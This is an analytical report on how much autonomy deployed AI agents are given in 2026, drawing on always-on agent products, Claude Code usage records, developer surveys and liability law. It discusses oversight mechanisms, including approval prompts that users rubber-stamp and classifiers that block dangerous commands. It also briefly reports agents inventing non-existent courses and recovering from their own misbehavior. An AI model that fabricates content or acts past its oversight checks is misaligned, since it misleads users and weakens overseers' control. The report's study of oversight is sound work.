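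OpenClaw relies on a regular "heartbeat", which one user's *OpenClaw Setup Guide* sets to every 30 minutes during waking hours. At each heartbeat, the agent can see the recent conversation and a file listing what to check, such as email, the calendar and upcoming trips, and decides whether to contact its owner. Most heartbeats end without a message. According to *When the Model Company Builds the Factory*, OpenClaw runs with the same system permissions as the person who launched it, so it can read, write and delete anything that person can.

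OpenAI's dots are much freer to start work than to finish it. A user can give a dot a goal, but when it has no task it looks for ways to help, as Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. While looking, it can read the user's apps but can't send or change anything. One tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval. Dots learn their owners' preferences from feedback and carry context from ChatGPT to Slack. An automatic check reviews actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information, and users define what a dot may do by itself, as OpenAI explains in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

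OpenAI launched dots on September 29 for some of its higher-paying subscribers. On December 2, it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that dots were available worldwide on the cheaper Plus plan and on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise.

Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Duet, is less widely available. It opened on October 21 as a research preview, with a waitlist, for paying subscribers in the United States. It watches users' connected apps, sends them a short brief each morning, and otherwise messages them only when something needs attention. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Duet checks with users before acting on their behalf, and the automatic classifier from Claude Code also reviews its actions.

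OpenAI was still testing a third design when Wired reported on it in August 2026. The company had added code for a "Persistent mode" to Codex, whose command-line version is open source. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) summarizes the report, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives more detail in *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026). Codex's existing modes stop after minutes or hours even if the task is unfinished, whereas the new one would keep going until someone put it to sleep. After answering the user's request, the agent would set itself follow-up tasks, work on them across sessions, and use past interactions to decide what to do next. Its instructions say that the mode does not widen its permissions and that it needs approval to change anything outside the user's own systems. OpenAI confirmed the test but had no immediate plans to release the mode.

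Other large companies have entered the market. Meta released its Muse agent in the United States on September 8, giving each user a dedicated cloud computer. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) also lists Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot among the agents that run on schedules or other triggers and work inside users' accounts. It adds that the companies handle approval of risky actions differently.

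In dots and Duet, the developers have greatly relaxed the limits on when an agent can start work, but have relaxed the limits on what it can do without permission much less. They may trust current models to notice a forgotten invoice but not to send it. However, a company might set the same limits for a near-perfect model, because a wrong invoice goes out in the customer's name, while an unnecessary suggestion does almost no harm.

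### What it costs to wake up

In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) recounts asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the limited launch. He said that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a slow start would help the company and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI later said that efficiency improvements had made the wider release possible.

Even to decide that there is nothing to do, an agent has to read its instructions, its notes and whatever has just arrived, and this reading might be where the money goes. For a rough estimate, suppose it comes to 20,000 tokens, input costs $3 per million tokens, and the agent makes one call each time it wakes. Each wake-up then costs 6 cents, excluding output, which is short if the agent decides to do nothing. The table shows the daily cost at this price and two others.

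| What starts the agent | Calls a day | At $1 per million | At $3 per million | At $5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five messages from a person | 5 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.50 |
| A timer every half hour | 48 | $0.96 | $2.88 | $4.80 |
| A call every 30 seconds | 2,880 | $57.60 | $172.80 | $288.00 |

At the middle price, running an agent on a half-hourly timer costs about $86 over 30 days, while calling the model every 30 seconds costs about $5,200. Cost alone would be a good reason to keep continuously thinking agents, such as the experimental Headlong, out of a mass-market product. It is a weaker reason to leave out a half-hourly timer. A business could easily afford $86 a month, but the expense would be significant for a company selling cheap subscriptions to millions of people. An agent that wakes only when an email arrives could cost even less.

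An agent's cost depends as much on how much it reads as on how often it wakes. *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a way for a harness to send only the new part of a conversation with each request. Replies start sooner, but the model still reads the whole conversation every time, so token use stays the same. At $3 per million tokens, a heartbeat that carried a 500,000-token conversation would cost $1.50, and 48 heartbeats a day would cost $72. A good memory system picks out the few notes that matter, which saves money and keeps the model on track.

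Doing work costs far more than checking for it. A run of 100 calls that starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call reads 11.9 million tokens in total. That costs about $36, as much as 12 days of half-hourly checks, though many providers charge less for repeated input, which would reduce this considerably. So an always-on agent is affordable if it usually finds nothing to do when it checks, but not if it gives itself a new project every time. This fits the report that Persistent mode, which assigns itself follow-up tasks, appeared to be among the most compute-intensive settings in Codex.

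### Reading autonomy from the code

An agent's harness sets so much of its autonomy that it should be possible to measure some of that autonomy without running the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein et al., 2025) proposes doing this by reading the orchestration code, the part of the harness that coordinates the model, its tools and any people involved. The method scores the code on the impact the agent can have and the oversight people have over it. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and on some applications that use it. Reading code costs less than testing an agent on real tasks, and it avoids the risk that the agent will do something harmful during the test.

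Wired did an informal version of the same check when it discovered Persistent mode. A reader of the code can find out what triggers an agent has, which actions it must get approved, whether anything makes it stop, and which limits the software enforces. A read-only connection stops a dot from sending an email whatever the model outputs, but the instruction in Persistent mode to message the user sparingly is only text in a prompt, which the model might not follow. Outsiders can't do this check on products whose code is private.

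The method scores the harness's code, so replacing a weak model with a strong one would not change the score. This helps separate design from capability, but readers cannot tell from a low score whether the model could have handled more. Conversely, the designs in this section are not evidence that a model can handle the autonomy they give it. They do establish that the boundary between sessions lies in replaceable software, since developers have replaced the person's message with a timer, and the person's help after a crash with a stored record, without changing the model.

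These examples don't establish that agents do good work without session boundaries. A company may release an always-on agent because it works well or because its competitors have released one, and OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes." Holloran's agents have started themselves five times a day since the summer, but he still reviews and merges their changes himself, so we can't know from his setup what his eight projects would look like if he had stopped checking.

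## Usage records from deployed agents

A harness's code shows when an agent may act, but not how long people let it work or why it stops. Usage records can show both. In the main study of these records, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a "deployment overhang".

The study used two sets of records. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API, the service that other companies' programs use to call Claude. The sample covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably link one request to the next, so it had to study each action in isolation. The other set came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, but this is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Claude classified the records because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the transcripts.

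### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn until Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable.

The longest turns, however, did change. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggested two reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work.

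The new users alone could explain a fall. Suppose they send as many requests as existing users, and none of their turns run long. The longest one in 1,000 of all turns is then the longest one in 500 of the existing users' turns, so the figure drops even though nobody has changed how they work. A change in who uses the product could also raise the figure, so it is hard to conclude much from a few months of movement.

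### Who stops the agent

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run on full auto-approval, approving no actions by hand, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

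Anthropic interprets the approval figures as a steady accumulation of trust, but the figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had therefore averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been willing to skip approvals from the beginning, and more cautious users may never have reached 750 sessions. Manual approval was also the default, so some of the shift may just be people finding the setting they wanted.

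When Claude stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Less often, they interrupted because they had received enough help to carry on alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds.

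An agent that lacks credentials is limited by its permissions. A correction may be a sign of a weak model, but even a very capable one needs to be told things that nobody wrote down. Claude also asks questions because Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A model might be able to choose an approach and still stop to ask because its training rewarded asking. A product team could discourage this with an instruction in the prompt, but training put the habit in the model's weights, and removing it wouldn't make the model more skilled.

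On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. These are shares of calls, not of agents, so a coding agent that makes 1,000 calls counts 1,000 times as much as an agent that makes one. The share of calls in which a person was steering the agent is probably lower than 73%, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, for instance when an agent was moderating somebody's message. However, Anthropic could not see whether people reviewed the work later, outside the API.

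People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. If people supervised mainly because they doubted the model, they might be expected to be more involved in complex tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and that a larger share of complex tasks may come from experienced users.

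### Does the growth point to an overhang?

Anthropic's main evidence for a deployment overhang is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly over time. If better models alone had caused the increase, the longest turns should have jumped in length at each model release. Anthropic inferred that other things were contributing, such as users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product, and that existing models could therefore handle more autonomy than they exercised.

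But a better model can also produce a smooth curve if people adopt it gradually. Suppose turns of over 45 minutes make up 2 in every 10,000 with the old model and 10 in every 10,000 with the new one. If a tenth of all use moves to the new model each week, the overall rate rises by 0.8 per 10,000 each week for ten weeks without a jump, even though only the model has changed. Users may also need a few weeks to discover what a new model can do. The curve Anthropic plotted is also a seven-day average, which would blur any jump a little further.

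Constant product updates fit Anthropic's interpretation better. *Wink* (2026) describes a live trial of software that helps coding agents recover from their own misbehavior. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session in the group that had it. The effect is small, but ten such improvements would cut interventions by about a third if their effects compounded. A team that ships changes every day could therefore produce a steady trend without a new model.

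Splitting the records by model would help separate these causes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* did this with Claude Code data from the company's customers in spring 2026. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed around 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it went above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, observed that the curve in Anthropic's study recovered from its dip when Opus 4.6 was released.

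So turn length may jump at releases after all, but the spike for Opus 4.7 is weak evidence of greater ability. The first people to try a new model probably have the most demanding work for it, and the figure soon fell back to about where Opus 4.6 had been. The flat line for Opus 4.6 is a bigger problem for Anthropic's explanation that growing trust lengthens turns. Users who had two months to get used to that model should have let it run longer, unless the most trusting of them had already moved to the next one.

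Turn length also depends on how fast the model generates output. Anthropic's Fast Mode generated Opus 4.6's output 2.5 times as fast as usual, so a 45-minute turn that consisted entirely of generating output would take 18 minutes, even though the agent would have worked just as independently.

A long turn may also contain little work. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) reports a second-by-second timing of a night on which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app. The run lasted 14.6 hours, but the model was working for 26% of it, or just under four hours. After a few changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features. Jellyfish Research likewise found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that was just checking something every ten minutes.

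Even if trust did make the turns longer, this implies spare ability only if the longer turns went well, and Anthropic gives no success rate for the 45-minute turns. Its closest evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic counts this as a second sign of an overhang, but the capability explanation also predicts it, since a better model succeeds more often and needs less help. To establish an overhang, Anthropic would have to find that people intervened less with the *same* model without getting worse results.

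### Forty-two minutes and five hours

Anthropic also compared its figures with METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. This roughly sevenfold difference doesn't show that Claude could handle seven times as much autonomy as it gets, because the time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while turn length measures how long Claude works.

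That calculation would mix two kinds of time, because five hours is how long a person would take to do the task and 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that finishes a five-hour job in 40 minutes has used all the ability that METR measured, but its turn lasts only 40 minutes. METR's tasks also involve no human interaction or real-world consequences, whereas in Claude Code users interrupt and Claude stops to ask questions.

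Anthropic makes these points itself and adds in a footnote that it does not attempt to reason across the two measures. Yet it writes in the main text that "together they suggest" that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The footnote's caution is better justified than this conclusion. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and stands to gain if customers decide that they have been holding Claude back. This doesn't make its data wrong, but it is a good reason to look for data from other sources.

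### Later records of coding agents

The three sets of records below all cover Claude Code.

| Whose turns | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactive users | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish customers | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Open-source developers who share their logs | To September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

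Jellyfish Research's method measures in minutes and cannot give a result below one, so its median of one minute is the lowest possible value. In all three sources, most turns are very short and a tiny fraction last around an hour. The sources differ too much in their users and definitions to show a trend.

The open-source figures come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions logged with the developers' consent. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. In the open-source sessions, users interrupted more often than Claude asked. They interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing, while Claude asked in about 3%. Newer models may ask less, or open-source developers may give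 clearer instructions, but either way clarifying questions seem to have limited autonomy less than the February study suggested.

Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Developers saved only 59% of the agents' code to their projects. People don't seem to be holding these agents back out of habit. Still, some corrections are changes of taste, and a model gave 87.5% of the sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100.

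In the same data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the saved code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Those sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as sessions in which people wrote all the code. Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to ask for help.

SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that collects traces of Claude and Codex sessions, measured the gaps between turns and found that agents spent 91.6% of session time waiting for a person, or 6.8 hours of an average 7.5-hour session. A few sessions that people left open for days raise this average a lot. Agents that could start their own work could have used the idle time, but the traces don't show whether they would have done anything useful with it.

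How much an agent does per prompt also depends on the person's skill at the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. A prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions by Claude, compared with about 12 for a prompt from an expert. The difference remained after adjusting for factors including the kind of work, its estimated value and the model family.

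The same family of models works for longer stretches when the person giving instructions knows the subject. This is evidence of latent capacity, since better instructions brought out more work without a new model. But that capacity depends on an expert being there, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if the agent had to decide for itself what to do. The study also left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Agents that run on timers would mostly fall into that category, so these records are least informative about the agents that have moved furthest from sessions that people start.

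### When Anthropic changed the default

Anthropic introduced the automatic classifier in March 2026 as an opt-in preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in this mode from August 14, though users with a pinned default kept it. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or other companies' clouds still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month. On October 22, it announced a similar change for most Claude apps.

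Anthropic justified the switch by arguing that manual approval had become a reflex. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence that asking people to approve every action gave much less protection than it seemed to.

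The 97% figure is less conclusive. If each prompt had an independent 3% chance of being rejected, a session with 50 prompts would have a 78% chance of at least one rejection (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). Some of those rejections may have kept the agent from wasting an hour, even if the rejected actions weren't dangerous.

The change looks promising as a natural experiment, an event that alters one cause but not others. The models were presumably the same the day before and the day after the switch, and Enterprise customers could serve as a comparison group for a few weeks. If people on the switched plans suddenly intervened less and got equally good results, the old default must have been limiting those models.

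Anthropic's figures can't settle this, because it published them a week before the switch. The closest is that auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers submitted about 25% more code changes. But those users had chosen the mode, or their employers had chosen it for them, and they may have been more productive anyway. A before-and-after comparison would also run into several problems:

- The heaviest users had often stopped approving actions already. Anthropic's staff told Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. The longest turns might therefore hardly change.
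- Competitors were moving at the same time. *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026) reports that Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic each extended how long their coding agents could run unattended in the week after the switch.
- Turn length could move the wrong way. If the clock keeps running while a permission prompt waits for someone at lunch, removing the prompt makes the turn shorter and the agent more autonomous.

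Anthropic had also spent months testing and strengthening the classifier, so the agent's model may have been ready for this much freedom long before the classifier was. The switch is therefore good evidence that permissions limited autonomy, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic could have changed them at any time. The switch affects only what an agent may do once it is running, and a person still starts most of these sessions.

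### Power users and weak demand

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) makes a similar claim about people who use chatbots. It defines the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. To estimate this gap, OpenAI counted the tokens that its models used for reasoning before they answered. Among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, a power user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many.

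Power users consumed almost three times as much reasoning per message as typical users, which means that much of the sevenfold gap comes from sending more messages. The gap is also a comparison between two groups of people, so it doesn't measure what the models can do. The heaviest users of almost any product use it several times as much as the typical user, so such a gap isn't by itself evidence of an overhang. OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy because it doesn't capture the tools' true ceiling. OpenAI also had a program to promote when it released the report. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) announced the report together with an expansion of OpenAI for Countries, which Osborne runs to encourage governments to adopt AI.

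The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, thought that talk of a capability gap was "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that most people don't have much need for the product. Only 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans argued that a better model may not help people who can't think of anything to ask this week.

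This is a good objection to treating light use as evidence of wasted ability. But Evans also acknowledged that the chatbot might be the wrong product for what people need, however good the model gets. That is close to the design explanation, and one could test it by offering people a different product and seeing whether they use it more.

Codex is roughly such a product, and people increasingly use it for office work as well as coding. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Yet fewer than 1% of individual users of OpenAI's products had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users at organizations and almost everyone at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, argue that if capability alone determined adoption, use would be similar wherever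 the same model was available.

The argument seems right but incomplete. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, they share tips, and agents can easily reach their files and systems. However, they also do an unusual amount of programming and research, which agents do best, and they may get new models early. So a law firm's lower use could still reflect what the model can do with legal work. For comparison, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's own legal department made Codex its main AI tool only around April 2026, well after the engineers did, and that its average lawyer now generates more than 85% of their AI output with Codex.

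The same report finds that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users made at least one request in May that would take a person over eight hours. These times are a model's estimates for the work requested, whether or not the agent completed it. By June, OpenAI's heaviest users, at the 99th percentile, were regularly generating more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires an average of more than two and a half agents running around the clock. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* adds that about half of Codex users now run more than one task at a time. Turn length does not measure this kind of growth, because three agents working for half an hour each produce three half-hour turns.

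In November, OpenAI published estimates that come closer to measuring what agents can do unaided in real work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The share also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

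These figures support the capability explanation for long tasks. OpenAI's researchers have about as few obstacles to using agents as anyone, yet the agents failed or got human help on most tasks longer than two hours. Some of that help may have been unnecessary, and better harnesses may account for part of the improvement. But a researcher could already leave most of the work of monitoring training runs to an agent, while on serving code they would have to step in, or accept failure, three times out of four.

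## Reasons developers and users give for limiting agents

Usage records show when people step in, but rarely why, and they don't show whether a developer considered giving an agent more freedom and decided against it. Interviews and surveys can help fill these gaps. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users and ran an online survey between April and November 2025. The survey drew 306 valid responses, including 86 about agents in production or in a pilot, which the paper calls deployed agents.

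### Ten steps and then a person

Respondents could skip any question, so the main figures rest on fewer than 86 answers.

| Deployed agents that... | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| run at most ten steps before they need a person's input | 68% | 60 |
| run at most four steps | 47% | 60 |
| mainly serve people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 |
| have people check the quality of their output | 74% | 31 |

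The respondents were not a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited them through events for agent builders, an online course and professional networks, and advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even with a random sample of the same size, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points either way.

One of the interviewed teams built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, always in that order, but it works out how to do each step. Sixteen of the 20 teams built agents around a structured workflow like this. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the real environment) with rigorous automated testing.

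Two of the survey figures are easy to overinterpret. The 68% includes agents with short tasks as well as agents with limits, because an agent that needs only four steps to answer a question will return to its user after four even if nobody has restricted it. The 74% is the share that used human checks at all, although Pan and colleagues write that this share depends "primarily" on human evaluation. Respondents could select any number of methods, and 52% selected evaluation by another model.

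### A deliberate limit, and the reason for it

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams limit autonomy on purpose, giving up some capability in exchange for control. As evidence, they note that undeployed agents, such as prototypes and research systems, were more likely to run for tens of steps or to have no limit. They infer that teams test high autonomy in the laboratory and reduce it before release.

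The survey did not follow individual agents from prototype to release, and the most autonomous prototypes may never have been released. A prototype can also fail at half its tasks without hurting anyone, so a high step limit is weak evidence that the agent used the extra steps well.

Even deliberate limits fit the capability explanation if developers set them because their agents are unreliable. Pan and colleagues report that reliability was developers' biggest challenge and that teams dealt with it by restricting what their agents could do.

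The survey evidence for that ranking is thin. Eleven of 29 respondents put "core technical performance" first, and this category also covers speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users. The interviews are more informative. They brought up three recurring problems:

- Seven teams lacked good tests for their task, so they relied on experts to review the output while they built some.
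- Five teams found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data.
- Five teams had trouble connecting the agent to older systems with their own security and compliance requirements.

Only the errors on complex tasks are clearly a weakness of the model. A better model would not write the missing tests or replace a bank's old database. Switching to a new model can also cause problems because the prompts and harness may depend on quirks of the old one, so one team kept older models running alongside newer ones.

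Security is hard to separate from reliability in these interviews. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates outages and proposes fixes, which an engineer carries out. Read-only access protects equally well against an attacker who hijacks the agent and an agent that is wrong. The teams said they put output quality ahead of security, although 69% of the agents covered by responses to a survey question on data retrieved confidential or sensitive information.

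Cost and speed seem to have mattered less. Pan and colleagues list cost as one reason deployed agents run few steps, but the teams they interviewed described running costs as negligible compared with the wages of the nurses and engineers whose time the agents saved. Two-thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. Five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses, including those with voice agents, where delays disrupt the conversation.

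All of this describes agents built on 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. The reasons may well still apply, but the ten-step figure is a poor guide to what developers allow now.

### Agents in hospitals

Medicine is a good place to look for reasons other than the model's capability, because hospitals have strict rules and a lot to lose. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, install or use medical AI. Nearly all said the systems they knew needed constant human oversight, and one called current systems "0% autonomous". Vendors were selling products as agents that could reason about patients independently, but in practice the products worked as closely supervised assistants.

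The interviewees cited both legal liability and the models' unreliability as reasons to limit agents. A surgeon may distrust a tool because the surgeon is "on the hook" if the operation goes badly. Under American malpractice law, doctors can be liable both for following bad advice from an AI system and for ignoring good advice. Interviewees also described failures that would give a hospital reason to check a system's output regardless of liability. When a professor of medicine asked a group of cooperating agents which clinical trials a patient was eligible for, the same question about the same patient sometimes produced four trials and sometimes none.

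Another obstacle was that some jobs involve many people. Ordering a wheelchair takes nurses, doctors, administrators and a lot of forms, so an agent that fills in the forms does only a small part of the job. Agents did best at low-risk paperwork, such as taking notes and billing. Some clinical tools also caught on where a clinician kept the final decision. One cut the time needed to program a patient's brain stimulator from 15 minutes to five, with the clinician still reviewing the settings.

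Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that these boundaries reflect liability and accountability as much as technical limits. Their interviews make this plausible but cannot show how much each factor contributes. They asked participants directly how regulatory, ethical and institutional constraints affected their willingness to use agents, which invites answers about constraints. They also spoke to few frontline clinicians. One startup founder combined the two explanations, saying that society has no framework for letting "something that's sometimes wrong" operate where the stakes are high. Such a framework might be easier to develop if the system were wrong far less often.

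### Thirty-one people try an agent

Users also limit agents. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed how companies advertised 102 agents to the public and found three intended uses: operating other software, creating documents, and finding and analyzing information. They then watched 31 people who had never used an agent try tasks, one for each use. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Each person normally attempted two tasks, with 20 minutes for each, using OpenAI's Operator or a rival called Manus, and thought aloud while working.

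Most participants finished their tasks and liked the agents. On a standard usability scale that runs to 100, average scores went from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. But Shome and colleagues had picked tasks that they knew the agents could do, and they still found five kinds of obstacle:

- People didn't know what the agents could do. When Operator asked one participant to take over and sign in to Google Slides, she felt that it was "throwing the job back" at her.
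- The agents expected trust that they had not earned. Some people did not want to hand over a password, and one complained that the agent had never asked whether he wanted one bed or two.
- The agents suited only one way of working. They tended to rush ahead, while some people wanted to plan the work themselves, edit the result directly or have a pause button.
- They produced too much text. Manus's log of its own actions went by faster than people could read it.
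- They did not recognize their own limits. Operator got stuck on websites that it could not control, and Manus invented courses that did not exist.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one malfunction. A better model might have avoided the invented courses and asked about the beds, but a product team could have added the pause button and shortened the log without changing the model. Participants wanted to choose their own flights for a different reason. Their preferences about airlines, stopovers and departure times depended on one another, and they found it easier to pick a flight than to explain how they would pick one.

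These users mostly wanted more say at the start of a job than the agents gave them. Some had no interest in watching the work in progress, and several said a slow agent would bother them less if it worked in the background. These preferences are compatible with long unattended runs if the agent asks the right questions first. They are less encouraging for agents that start work unprompted, which the study did not test.

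### Who answers for a mistake

Companies that limit agents can also cite the law. The best-known rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

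The article does not generally require a person to start the system or approve each action. It specifically requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. An agent that started itself every hour could in principle comply if a competent person could follow its work and stop it. Mitchell and colleagues take a much stricter position, arguing that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

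The rule also hasn't taken effect. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Companies may be preparing early, and cautious ones could become more cautious because most of the technical standards defining compliance are unfinished, but Article 14 can't explain why chatbots waited for a prompt in 2023.

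Developers and users can also be liable for damage their agents cause. Since January 1, 2026, California has barred a defense that some AI developers had tried to use, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or argue that others share the blame. A company therefore can't escape responsibility by giving its agent more independence, and a record of human approvals might help it show that it took care.

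New EU product liability rules explicitly cover software (European Commission, *EU adapts product liability rules to digital age and circular economy*, 2024). Liability is strict, so an injured person must show that a defective product caused the damage but need not prove negligence. The rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and can apply to older ones after a substantial update (Product Law Perspective, 2026). They deal mainly with injuries and damaged property, so they probably matter more for an agent that runs machinery than for one that sends a wrong invoice.

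These laws may make companies keep a person in charge of consequential actions, but they evidently have not stopped companies from releasing agents that start work by themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all based in California, launched always-on agents within ten months of the state's new law taking effect.

### Reasons people may not mention

Developers who answer a survey have some incentive to give a respectable reason. A team might say it limits its agent to ten steps for reliability when ten was the default and nobody has reconsidered it. Pan and colleagues report that the teams they interviewed commonly set a maximum number of steps or model calls to keep response times down, and typically chose the number by rule of thumb. A team that has never run its agent for 50 steps can sincerely believe, without knowing, that 50 would be too many.

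Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with a solution that used no agent, such as existing software or a person doing the work. Presumably even fewer had compared it with a more autonomous version of the same agent, though the survey didn't include a question about trying less restricted versions.

What people say about supervision may also differ from how they supervise. A team can truthfully report that a person approves every action even if that person has stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's figures suggest that many Claude Code users had stopped reading them. People's stated trust in agents can also differ from their behavior. One participant in the Johnny study said he would plan a trip manually and then compare his plan with the agent's, because he still did not trust it completely. Yet he happily accepted a slide deck from an agent, saying it would have taken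 him days or weeks to make. Shome and colleagues could notice this difference because they watched people work, whereas an interview would have captured only what he said about trust.

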